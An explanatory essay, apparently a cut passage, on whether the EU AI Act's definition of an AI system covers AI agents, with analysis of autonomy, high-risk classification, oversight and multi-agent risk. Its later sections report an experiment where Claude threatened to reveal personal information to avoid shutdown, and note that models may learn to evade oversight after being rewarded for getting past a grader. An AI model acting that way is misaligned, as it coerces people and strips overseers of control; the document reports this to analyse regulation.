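# Does the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system adequately cover AI agents?

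## What the Act means by autonomy, and whether AI agents meet its definition

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. It mainly regulates AI systems, which Article 3(1) defines, but it also covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These models can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build them into many different products. A model is a component of an AI system, which is the working product that somebody builds around it.

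The Act assigns duties according to role. A provider develops a system or a model (or has someone else develop it) and places it on the market, or puts the system into service, under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. *Article 3*, the European Commission's official online text of the Act's 68 definitions, defines both terms.

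"AI agent" is not one of the Act's 68 defined terms. It ordinarily means an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using outside tools, with limited human involvement. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a compliance guide for firms that provide agents, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as software that breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls on databases or other programs, completes intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes things outside itself (such as by sending an email or making a payment), and adjusts its plan based on the results. They think the legislature deliberately left the term undefined because it wanted to regulate systems by what they do, so that the law would not need a new definition for each new design.

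Whether the Act's definition "adequately covers" agents involves three questions: whether agents are AI systems at all, so that the Act's rules for systems apply to them; whether the duties attached to an agent grow with its autonomy; and whether those duties suit software that acts on its own. One can easily answer yes to the first and no to the other two. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act, so being in scope has little effect by itself. Much of the criticism concerns the third question. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), for example, argues that the Act regulates discrete artefacts on the assumption that their risks are identifiable, whereas an agent's risks often emerge when somebody puts it in a new setting or gives it new means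 of acting. This can be true even of software that clearly meets the definition in Article 3(1).

### The seven elements and a refund agent

For example, an online shop might use an AI agent for customer service. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent reads the complaint, looks up the order in the shop's database, concludes that the shop owes the customer a refund, issues it through a payment service and writes a reply.

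In its guidelines, the European Commission divides the definition in Article 3(1) into seven elements. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically. They are still the most detailed official interpretation. Under that interpretation, the refund agent easily meets most of the elements.

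An AI agent is machine-based because it runs on hardware and software. This requirement excludes almost nothing, since under the guidelines even biological systems meet it if they provide computing capacity.

The refund agent has objectives. A system's objectives can be explicit, such as a cost function written by its developer, or implicit in its behaviour. The Commission distinguishes objectives from intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind. The refund agent's objective might be to resolve complaints correctly, while its intended purpose might be to handle returns for a retailer's customer-service department under conditions set out in the provider's instructions. The two are easily confused, and intended purpose matters most when the Act classifies systems by risk.

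Under the Act, an AI system "infers" how to generate outputs from the input it receives. This criterion accounts for most of what the definition excludes. Recital 12, part of the explanatory preamble that courts and regulators use to interpret the Act, excludes software that only executes rules written by people. A script that refunds every order under €50 returned within 14 days would therefore not qualify. An agent that runs on a language model meets the criterion because the model learned from data how to produce its answers. Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI systems?* that this criterion, the main one in the definition, remains vague when applied to real examples. Their criticism is fair for borderline statistical software, where the Commission's guidelines rely on phrases like "basic data processing". The vagueness hardly matters for agents built on large language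 models, since the guidelines name deep learning as one of the techniques that meet the criterion.

The agent's outputs are of the kinds the Act lists: "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The reply to the customer is content. The refund looks like a decision, which the Commission's guidelines describe as the result of a fully automated process that produces an outcome in the system's surroundings without human intervention. Under the guidelines, a recommendation that software applies automatically becomes a decision. So an agent that recommends refunds for a clerk to approve would be making decisions if the shop removed the clerk, even though nothing inside the software had changed.

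The outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments" because they move money and change the order record. Under the definition, a system "may" exhibit adaptiveness after deployment, so this element is optional. Nannini and colleagues count an agent's accumulating memory as adaptiveness. Recital 12 uses the narrower-sounding term "self-learning capabilities", and it is debatable whether a file of saved notes qualifies, but an agent without any adaptiveness would still be an AI system.

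That leaves autonomy.

### What the autonomy clause requires

Article 3(1) covers systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Recital 12 explains this as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", together with some capability to operate without human intervention. In paragraphs 14 to 21 of its guidelines, the European Commission describes a range from systems in which people perform every task through manually operated functions to systems that run with no human involvement. Only the fully manual systems fall outside the definition.

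The bar is very low, as the Commission's own example makes plain. A system that cannot do anything until a person types something in still has some independence, provided that it then generates an output that no human controlled by hand or "explicitly and exactly specified". An ordinary chatbot meets that test every time it answers a question. Here is how the clause treats four products that most people would rank very differently:

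| Product | What a person does | Meets the autonomy element? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purely manual tool | Performs every operation by hand | No |
| Chatbot | Types each question | Yes |
| Refund agent with a clerk | Approves each refund | Yes |
| Refund agent left running overnight | Nothing until morning | Yes |

The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" suggests a scale, but it works as a minimum. The Commission's guidelines call the "level of autonomy" a necessary condition, which is confusing because no particular level is necessary. The Commission seems to mean, as its next sentence says, that any system with "some reasonable degree" of independence meets this part of the definition. The guidelines add "reasonable" to the wording of recital 12 without explaining it, but it is hard to think of an agent that the word would exclude. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating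 AI agents*, also read the phrase as a minimum. They add the gloss "i.e., sufficient" after "varying" when they quote it.

The autonomy clause also adds little to the inference element. The Commission writes that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand", and that a system's capacity to infer outputs brings about its autonomy. If software infers its own output, nobody specified that output exactly, which is enough independence to satisfy the clause. But a system can be autonomous without meeting the inference element. The guidelines place classical heuristic programs outside the definition, such as a chess program that evaluates positions with fixed formulas and searches ahead. This program chooses its moves without human help, so it is independent in the relevant sense, but it is not an AI system because of how it reaches its answer.

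The phrase "varying levels" comes from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation whose definition of AI many governments have borrowed. Hacker and Holweg note that Article 3(1) follows the version that the OECD updated in November 2023. In that version, the OECD observes in a separate closing sentence that AI systems differ in how autonomous and how adaptive they are after deployment, but doesn't make this a test. The EU's drafters put the observation inside the definition itself, where readers naturally take each phrase as a condition, so it became a requirement for every system. The OECD still treats autonomy as a matter of degree. Nannini and colleagues report that it has proposed a typology that sorts agentic systems by level of autonomy, among other things.

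The Commission returns to levels of autonomy in paragraph 21 of the guidelines, where it calls the level "an important consideration" for a provider designing human oversight or other safeguards. This passage concerns what a provider must do once its system is already in scope.

### The Commission's answer on agents

The European Commission addresses agents directly in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an undated entry on its AI Act Service Desk, a website that answers questions about the law. It starts from a minimal working definition, under which an agent must be able to take in input from its environment and execute actions that may affect that environment, for instance by issuing function calls (structured commands that other software carries out). The Commission writes that agents are not a separate category under the Act, but that the definitions of an AI system and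 of a general-purpose AI model are "sufficient to cover AI agents". The rules for systems and models therefore apply to agents too.

The Commission says an agent will "typically" contain a general-purpose AI model and constitute an AI system, because it will usually have some form of interface. It explains that it cannot be more precise because "AI agent" has no legal definition and people use the term for different kinds of artefact. It also describes its regulatory thinking on agents as "only preliminary". That phrase dates from at least April 2026, when Nannini and colleagues quoted it and complained that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, had published no guidance specifically on agents.

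Officials have been about as cautious in person. In 2025 the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, shared "preliminary observations" that raised doubts about whether agents always qualify as AI systems, according to Bertuzzi (2025), *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, a report for the news service MLex. In April 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2026), *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*, she described the Act as reaching agents mainly through its provisions on general-purpose AI systems and on generative AI. A general-purpose AI system is defined as an AI system that is built on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes, so "mainly" does not change the answer on whether agents are in scope. Hacker and Holweg add that the criterion is what the system can do, whatever its deployer uses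 it for. A shop that used a versatile agent only for refunds would still have a general-purpose AI system, though they think the label makes little practical difference.

Lawyers outside the Commission are less guarded. Nannini and colleagues write that an agent "satisfies every element of this definition", and they read the autonomy clause as covering everything from agents that need confirmation for every action to fully autonomous ones. Hacker and Holweg find the clause "almost tailor-made for agents". This reasoning holds up well for cases like the refund agent. The doubts concern less ordinary cases, three of which are discussed below.

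### Is an action an output?

Article 3(1) lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs. One could argue that a refund is none of these, because it is an action. Bertuzzi reported that in 2025 Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to clarify its position and warned that the current definition may not capture agents' autonomous actions.

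Hacker and Holweg think that actions count as outputs, because the Act's list of outputs opens with "such as" and so is not exhaustive, and because an agent's action is based on numbers or text that the underlying model produced first. The only source they cite for the contrary view is a March 2026 Euractiv news report by Moreau and Henning, "Could agents be the next stumbling block for Europe's AI rules?"

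Their reading seems right, and the case for it is stronger than they make it. To issue the refund, the language model generates a short structured command with the order number and the amount, which the payment service executes. That command is an output even if the movement of money is not. The same agent also produces a written reply and a conclusion about who owes what. Anyone who wanted to exclude it from Article 3(1) on this ground would have to show that it generates no outputs at all. The Commission's account of a "decision" also supports this reading, since it already includes an outcome in the world produced without human intervention.

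### Is a model without an interface a system?

The Commission's qualifier "typically" depends on interfaces and is based on recital 97. Under that recital, AI models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" but become systems when someone adds further components, "such as for example a user interface".

Suppose the refund agent has no screen or chat window. It starts at midnight, works through a queue of complaints and stops. It can still meet the definition, because the recital gives a user interface only as an example of what turns a model into a system. Requiring an interface would also have a strange result, since it would exclude an agent that runs with nobody watching it. Hacker and Holweg give a longer list of what turns a model into a system, made up of a user interface, data pipelines, deployment infrastructure "and/or" a defined operational context. The refund agent has all of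 these except the user interface.

They also explain why the distinction between model and system makes technical sense. A model is a function, which they write as y = f(x; θ), where x is the input, y is the output and θ stands for the parameters set by training. The function can't issue a refund by itself. Somebody has to write a program that feeds it the complaint, extracts the command from its answer, passes the command to the payment service and feeds back the result. Engineers call this program scaffolding, and together with the model it forms a system. The Act's terms are consistent with this distinction, since a firm can place a model on the market, but only systems can be put into service or have deployers.

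An agent therefore usually involves two things the Act regulates, a system and a model, which often have different providers. If a software firm builds the refund agent on another company's language model, the software firm is the provider of the system and the other company is the provider of the model. The shop that uses the agent is the deployer.

Hacker and Holweg point out that the Act leaves open how to treat additions to a model that stop short of a deployable system. Their example is a retrieval component, which fetches documents for the model to use. They would count it as part of the system because it does not change the model's parameters, but the Act does not spell this out. The European Commission expressly left the difference between systems and general-purpose models out of its guidelines on the definition.

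It is hard to find a working agent that the Act misses altogether. A vendor might use the word "agent" for a bare model that it has trained to use tools. If the model is general-purpose, the Act's rules for models apply. A narrow model with nothing built around it is neither a general-purpose model nor an AI system under the Act, but it also cannot act on anything. Once someone connects it to a payment service and sets it running, the result is an AI system. The grey zone between models and systems may well leave people unsure who the provider is, or which rules apply to which part.

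### Automation and autonomy

Hacker and Holweg remark in passing that the Act conflates automation with autonomy, a complaint Hacker had made in 2024 comments on the final text. They do not develop the point there, but their description of agents suggests what the difference might be. A tool or workflow, such as a search assistant that someone opens when needed, executes its steps once a user prompts it. An agent, such as software that monitors a customer's account and sends out marketing messages, executes steps without specific permission or instigation. Recital 12 does not make that distinction. It is about how far a system can run without people, so the search assistant also qualifies as autonomous because it composes an answer without human involvement.

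Nannini and colleagues support the complaint in a footnote, perhaps unintentionally. They define "full autonomy" as the fifth level in ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard, where the levels are levels of automation. They distinguish this from a system that could change its own goals or domain of use without outside control, which they consider science fiction. If that is right, "autonomy" in the Act means automation. This doesn't cause a problem for the Act's scope, because the requirement is low enough that both the search assistant and the account monitor meet it. It would matter to anyone who hoped to use the clause to distinguish between them.

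*Mind The Gap* (2026) makes the criticism more harshly. It says the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" shows "a profound mechanical misunderstanding", because in computer science an agent's autonomy is not a "level" or slider. An agent runs in a loop, calls tools and finds paths to its objective that nobody programmed. The criticism is partly right. Software either has such a loop or does not, and the clause does not distinguish between the two. But the amount of human involvement, which recital 12 is about, does come in degrees, and the people who run an agent can adjust it. The shop could let its agent issue refunds of up to €50 alone and send larger ones to a clerk, and a month later raise the limit to €500. The agent would then be more independent, but its status under Article 3(1) would be the same.

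## Which duties an agent's provider faces, and how far autonomy affects them

Raising the refund limit would not change the provider's duties either, because very few of the Act's duties apply just because a system is an AI system. In paragraph 63 of its guidelines on the definition, the Commission lists the rules that some AI systems face: the prohibitions in Article 5, the rules for high-risk systems under Article 6 and the transparency rules in Article 50. Companies that provide general-purpose AI models have separate duties under Chapter V.

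That paragraph leaves out a mild duty in Article 4, which applies to every provider and deployer of an AI system. It concerns "AI literacy", meaning that staff understand the systems they work with. Firms used to have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act, now requires them only to take measures to support it.

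The other duties need a further trigger, and they apply from different dates:

| Duties | Trigger | Apply from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibitions (Article 5) | A banned practice | 2 February 2025 (2 December 2026 for the ban that the Omnibus added) |
| Model providers' duties (Chapter V) | Placing a general-purpose AI model on the market | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency (Article 50) | Direct interaction with people, or generated content | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for marking the output of some older systems) |
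| High-risk rules, Annex III | An intended use on the Act's list | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules, Annex I | A role in a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The Omnibus that delayed them entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the Annex III rules were due to apply, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman. The EU gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Those standards are still late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

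### Prohibitions, transparency and model duties

The European Commission considers the AI Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents, and warns that providers may need to design safeguards against both practices. Hacker and Holweg argue that these two bans, and the ban on social scoring, apply if a system can generally exhibit the prohibited behaviour. That overstates the manipulation ban, which requires a system to deploy manipulative techniques in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, and so does not cover an agent that could manipulate customers but never does. They are right, however, that the provider need not have intended the manipulation, since the ban also covers techniques that merely have the effect of distorting people's behaviour.

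An EU ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 concerns AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It covers providers of systems built for that purpose, as well as providers whose systems lack adequate safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material. The EU legislature can therefore regulate providers based on what their systems foreseeably do, although it chose a different approach for high-risk systems.

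Article 50 is more likely to affect an ordinary agent. A provider must ensure that people who interact directly with an AI system know that it is one, unless this is obvious, so the refund agent needs a disclosure if customers chat with it. Hacker and Holweg think an agent that makes a booking through an automated website needs no disclosure. They think the same of an agent that emails the restaurant when the booking fails, because the recipient only reads its output. This second conclusion is less secure than they suggest, because if the restaurant replies with a question and the agent answers, the staff are having a conversation with it. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated.

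The firm that builds an agent usually has no duties under Chapter V. The company behind the language model must document it, comply with copyright rules and inform the firms that build on it. If the model's high-impact capabilities make it a model with systemic risk, the company must also evaluate it, assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Hacker and Holweg, drawing on the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, explain that connecting a model to tools or writing scaffolding for it does not make the builder a model provider. Retraining the model can make the builder a provider if it takes more than roughly a third of the original training computation.

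### How an agent becomes high-risk

High-risk status brings the longest list of duties, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the most detailed official account of who has these duties but, like the guidelines on the definition, are not binding. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026. No final version had appeared by early December, so the paragraphs discussed here are from the May draft and may still change.

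A provider can fall under the high-risk rules in two ways. The first is Article 6(1), which applies if the AI system is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU product law requires an outside body to assess the product. The Omnibus narrowed the term "safety component". Under its recital 7, software intended only for convenience, automation or user assistance does not count as one just because it runs inside a regulated product. Article 6(1) will apply to few office agents.

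Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. The European Commission stresses in paragraph 65 that the list is exhaustive, so Article 6(2) does not cover any other use, however risky.

The provider decides whether a system has a listed use by looking at its intended purpose. Paragraph 70 of the draft calls this "the only relevant determinant" and states that human involvement "has no effect on the classification". The European Commission reasons that having a person approve a system's outputs does not change what those outputs are for. Providers of high-risk systems must arrange human oversight, so that oversight cannot also exempt a system from the high-risk category.

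A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it qualifies for the exemption in Article 6(3), which the Commission calls the "filter". The exemption covers a system that only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions or prepares for an assessment. Under paragraph 71, the way people work with a system can help to show, for example, that its task is preparatory, but a provider cannot obtain the exemption "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The filter never applies to systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work.

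Agents often work in groups, and a provider might try to avoid the high-risk rules by dividing a job among several. Suppose an employer uses one agent to convert CVs into a standard format, another to extract qualifications and a third to rank the applicants. The first agent would be exempt on its own, because its task is narrow and procedural. But in paragraph 75 the European Commission treats linked components, including "agentic AI systems", as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. All three agents would therefore count as one high-risk system. Under paragraph 76, a function can keep its exemption if it is separable and does not feed into the decision.

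Paragraph 90 is broader, perhaps by accident. Under it, the filter is unavailable to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without the condition being repeated that the parts serve a high-risk purpose together. Read literally, this means an interview scheduler would lose its exemption as soon as someone connected it to other agents. The paragraph also refers back to paragraph 72, which is about the meaning of "natural persons". The passage seems to need further editing, so paragraph 75 is the safer guide for now.

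### Agents sold for general use

It is much harder to identify the intended purpose of a general assistant than that of a product sold for screening CVs, because customers can ask the assistant to handle email, spreadsheets, bookings and many other tasks. Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". A provider also cannot rely on a disclaimer in its terms of service if its marketing promotes the uses that the disclaimer rules out.

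The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. The firm points out that many providers of general-purpose AI explicitly advertise uses in recruitment and human resources. They may find the presumption hard to rebut.

Hacker and Holweg, writing a month before the draft appeared, argue that a system is high-risk only if its provider specifically intended a high-risk use, and that general capability alone is not enough. Their best evidence is Article 25(1)(c). It places the provider's duties on anyone who changes the purpose of a system that "has not been classified as high-risk" so that it becomes high-risk, and it expressly includes general-purpose AI systems. They say this rule would be obsolete if all general-purpose systems were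 high-risk from the start.

This is a good argument against treating every general-purpose system as high-risk, but the Commission does not propose that. Under paragraph 12, a system stays outside the high-risk category if its vendor clearly and consistently excludes high-risk uses, and Article 25(1)(c) applies to a customer who uses it for recruitment anyway. Hacker and Holweg disagree with the Commission about vendors that neither promote nor exclude high-risk uses. They regard an exclusion as an extra precaution, whereas paragraph 12 makes it close to compulsory.

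The Act gives each side some support. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as including "the specific context and conditions of use", which is hard to reconcile with inferring a purpose from a provider's silence. But it also counts sales materials as evidence of purpose, which supports the Commission where a vendor advertises recruitment features and disclaims them in the small print. Paragraph 12 is weakest where it relies on high-risk uses being "reasonably foreseeable". The Act treats predictable uses outside the intended purpose separately, as reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the Commission draws the same distinction in paragraph 10. A court could well accept paragraph 12 for a vendor that disclaims advertised features in the small print, but reject it for one that is merely silent.

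The outcome would determine who has to do the compliance work. On Hacker and Holweg's reading, a company that buys a general office agent and uses it to shortlist job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If paragraph 12 applies, the vendor already had the provider's duties when it put the agent on the market, and the company is only a deployer. Neither reading depends on how independently the agent works.

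### Refunds and CVs, with and without a person

A provider might instead sell an agent for screening CVs. This agent reads job applications, scores the candidates and invites the best ones to an interview. Like the refund agent, it could run with a person approving every step or with nobody involved.

| | A person approves every step | Nobody is involved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refund agent | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |
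| CV-screening agent | High-risk | High-risk |

The CV agent is high-risk in both versions because point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. In its draft, the European Commission classifies an almost identical tool as high-risk, even though the recruiters for whom it ranks applicants "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement" the recommendations. The filter would not help the CV agent, since scoring candidates on their personal data is profiling. Nannini and colleagues also use CV screening as an example, and point out that the same model with the same tools can carry very different obligations in another field.

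The refund agent is not high-risk in either version, because Annex III does not cover refunds. An agent that issued thousands of mistaken refunds overnight could seriously harm the shop, but that would not change its classification. The agent would become high-risk if the provider also intended it to judge whether customers could afford to pay in instalments, because point 5(b) of Annex III covers assessments of creditworthiness. It would be high-risk even if a clerk approved every judgement.

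Hacker and Holweg imagine a more worrying case, an autonomous coding agent that writes, tests and installs security updates on laptops and tablets around the world. They conclude that it falls outside the high-risk rules because it fits no category in Annex I or Annex III.

### Where the degree of autonomy counts

Autonomy does affect a few of the Act's other provisions. For high-risk systems, the most direct is Article 14(3), which requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider must build these measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The two versions of the CV agent are in the same category, but the provider of the unsupervised one has more to do. That provider might need to cap the number of rejections the agent can send before someone reviews a sample. Article 14 requires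 that people can oversee the system effectively, but not that a person approves each step. An agent that nobody could monitor or stop would therefore not comply.

Human involvement also affects one of the transparency duties for deployers. Under Article 50(4), a firm that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a company whose agent compiles a market overview and sends it to clients or the general public. If an editor checks the overview first, the company does not need to label it.

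When the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, Article 7(2) requires it to take into account, among other things, how far the AI system acts autonomously and whether a person can override it. The Commission could therefore respond to more independent agents by adding uses, but Article 7(1) limits it to uses that fall within the eight existing areas and are at least as risky as those already listed. It could probably add a new use in employment, but not retail refunds. An added use would cover every system intended for it, including systems where a person approves each step.

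Annex XIII lists the criteria by which the European Commission can designate a general-purpose AI model as one with systemic risk. Point (e) includes the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it has access to. The Commission says such factors "can be decisive". They matter less for the largest models, because the Act already presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Point (e) is more useful for a smaller model that works unusually well as an agent.

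Once a model has this status, its provider must manage the risks that come from its autonomy. It can show this by following the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice. The European Commission points to several passages in the Code's safety and security chapter. Under these, providers should consider, among other things, whether a model can operate autonomously and plan far ahead, what tools it can use, how much human oversight it has and how it interacts with other AI systems. They should also test a model with scaffolding and tools like those it will have in use, which is the closest these rules come to testing an agent. The European Parliament notes that following the Code, unlike following a harmonised standard, does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

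The Code is written for the companies that provide the models. The Act places no comparable duty on the firm that builds the refund agent to assess how much money the agent can safely spend without supervision.

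## How well the Act's duties fit systems that act on their own

In a short talk, *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, Robin Staes-Polet (2025) outlined a forthcoming report on how the Act applies to agents. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, published the report, *Ahead of the Curve* by Amin Oueslati and Staes-Polet, six weeks later, in June 2025. In the talk, Staes-Polet treated an agent as a system built on a general-purpose model, so the Act's rules for those models apply, and the high-risk rules also apply if the agent's use is high-risk. He did not criticise the Act's definition of an AI system. He left open which agents count as high-risk, and the Commission has since partly answered this question in its draft guidelines.

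According to The Digital Transformation Playbook, a podcast that summarised the report, the report groups its measures under four headings: risk assessment, transparency tools, technical controls and human oversight. Model providers, system providers and deployers share responsibility for these measures. To identify risks, for example, the model provider maps the broad ways harm could arise, the system provider works out more specific scenarios, and the deployer mainly fills in a form. Staes-Polet said that model providers bear a particular responsibility because they have the most resources and technical expertise.

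*Ahead of the Curve* concludes that technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents" (quoted by Nannini and colleagues). This matters because a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the Act. Oueslati's later paper with Kathrin Gardhouse and Noam Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, offers some reasons for pessimism: the committee that writes the standards draws its members largely from industry, and existing standards do not yet reflect what is distinctive about agents. Nannini and colleagues add that the best surveys of attacks on agents came out too late for the drafters of the cybersecurity standard. But they also report that the draft risk management standard requires providers to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness, so the standards may turn out better than *Ahead of the Curve* predicted in 2025.

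### Accuracy and the vending machine

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider must declare the system's accuracy level and the metrics used in the instructions. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, these requirements work for tasks with checkable answers, such as image recognition, but not for many of the tasks people give to agents.

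Its main example is a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in its office. Claude had to choose the stock, set prices and make a profit. It found suppliers for the speciality drinks that employees wanted, but it repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked. By the end of the month the machine had lost money. At one point Claude offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When someone told it it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team.

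Anthropic repeated the experiment months later with improved models, better oversight tools and a second agent acting as "CEO". Results improved substantially in its own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

Article 15 would not have applied to the vending machine, which is not a high-risk system, but even if it had, probably no accuracy figure would have warned the newspaper what to expect. The CV-screening agent, which is high-risk, has the same problem. Its provider can measure how often it reads a job title correctly, but two good recruiters may disagree about whether it invited the best candidates. The consistency requirement doesn't help much, since evaluators usually measure consistency as variation in accuracy or robustness over time.

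Article 15 is more flexible than this criticism suggests. It requires "relevant" metrics, so the provider of the CV agent could report separate figures for the steps that have right answers and explain that the final ranking has no right answer. But providers may choose the figures that make their systems look best, at least until standards specify which figures to report.

The robustness duty fits agents better. Under Article 15(4), high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from their interaction with people. That seems to cover employees who talk an agent into discounts. *Regulating AI Agents* objects that the Act is aimed mainly at technical faults, since it suggests remedies like backups and fail-safe plans. These would not help with an agent that pursues its goal by means nobody wanted. In another Anthropic experiment, set in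 a simulated company, Claude learned from emails that management planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan, even though no component had failed.

Article 9 fills part of this gap. It requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks continuously throughout the system's lifecycle, which *Regulating AI Agents* accepts is more compatible with agents. But Article 9(3) limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and the paper argues that this leaves out harm from behaviour the provider did not foresee. That seems too pessimistic, because Article 9(2) also makes providers evaluate risks that monitoring reveals after the system is on the market, and many of these have a simple technical remedy. For example, a minimum price would have stopped Claude from selling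 metal cubes at a loss.

The limit matters more when the harm depends on which accounts and tools the deployer lets the agent use. The Act requires deployers to do little about performance beyond monitoring the system and keeping logs.

The other reply to the critics is that providers of models with systemic risk also have duties. The Code of Practice makes loss of control one of four risks that every such provider must assess. A policy brief by CERNAI (2026) argues that the Act's product-style view of risk fails for agents, but it also describes several of the Code's sources of risk, including the ability to evade human oversight, as "recognisably agentic". *Regulating AI Agents* regards these duties as the Act's most significant response to agents that perform badly, but expects them to work better against a single harmful action than against an agent that gradually adopts a bad strategy.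 The duties also do not help with ordinary failures, such as mistaken refunds, because these are not systemic risks.

### Oversight of fast and irreversible actions

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to enable its overseers to understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its outputs and halt it in a safe state, for instance with a stop button. *Regulating AI Agents* calls the underlying assumptions naive, because people may not be able to follow an agent in real time or undo what it has done. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has specified in advance what should trigger it, which is difficult for software meant to handle new situations. A rollback needs a safe state to return to. If the CV agent wrongly rejects 4,000 applicants in an hour, a stop button can prevent further rejections but cannot recall the emails already sent.

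Nannini and colleagues take this problem seriously but think that Article 14 can cope with it. The article requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", so people can review many actions afterwards. But if an action is irreversible and leaves an unacceptable risk, the provider must build in a way for people to intervene before it happens. A cap on how many applicants the CV agent can reject without review would do this. While an agent waits for approval, it could continue with any steps that do not depend on the action on hold.

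They also warn against relying on instructions to the model. During training, a model may learn to evade oversight, for example because it was rewarded for getting past a grader, and it may then do so even if its instructions forbid it. It is safer to limit what the connected software allows the model to do. For example, an agent that summarises emails needs permission to read them but not to send or delete them.

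This is the more convincing reading of Article 14, which lists reversing an output as only one option alongside disregarding or overriding it. But every pause for approval makes the agent less autonomous, and *Regulating AI Agents* notes that oversight can undermine the main reason for using an agent.

The paper also argues that deployers do not have to carry out the oversight measures that providers must specify. Article 26 clearly requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people, to monitor the system and to suspend it if serious risks arise, but according to the paper, their general duty to follow the instructions probably does not extend to complex oversight arrangements. That duty does seem to cover simpler measures. If the instructions tell an employer to check a sample of rejections every day, an employer who never does so is not following them.

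### Agents from different providers

Suppose a customer's personal shopping agent writes to a shop's refund agent about a broken kettle. The shopping agent finds that certain phrases get a refund faster and starts to use them for everything the customer buys. Each agent may be working as its provider intended, and neither provider can see the other's records.

Nugteren's policy brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila discusses this kind of risk, where the agents come from different providers and no one has full visibility. It cites a stock-market crash in which trading algorithms temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes, although no individual system had malfunctioned. *Regulating AI Agents* describes a slower harm in Germany, where researchers found that adaptive pricing algorithms at petrol stations had colluded to raise margins.

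The Act mostly regulates one system at a time. The Commission's draft guidelines treat linked agents as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, but a buyer's agent and a seller's agent have no common purpose. Article 15(4) mentions errors that arise from interaction with "other systems", and *Regulating AI Agents* suggests that it could require resilience to failures among several agents. Even on that reading, the article would apply only to high-risk systems, and each provider would be responsible only for its own system.

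The Code of Practice gets closer, since it tells model providers to consider collusion and failures of coordination between AI systems. Gardhouse and Oueslati, in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, object that it does not explain how to reduce these risks or whether model providers are responsible for them. They want technical standards and guidance from the AI Office to settle such questions. Guidance could clarify what a model provider should test, but making two unrelated companies share their logs through guidance would be harder, because the Act contains no general duty to do so.

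### Behaviour that drifts

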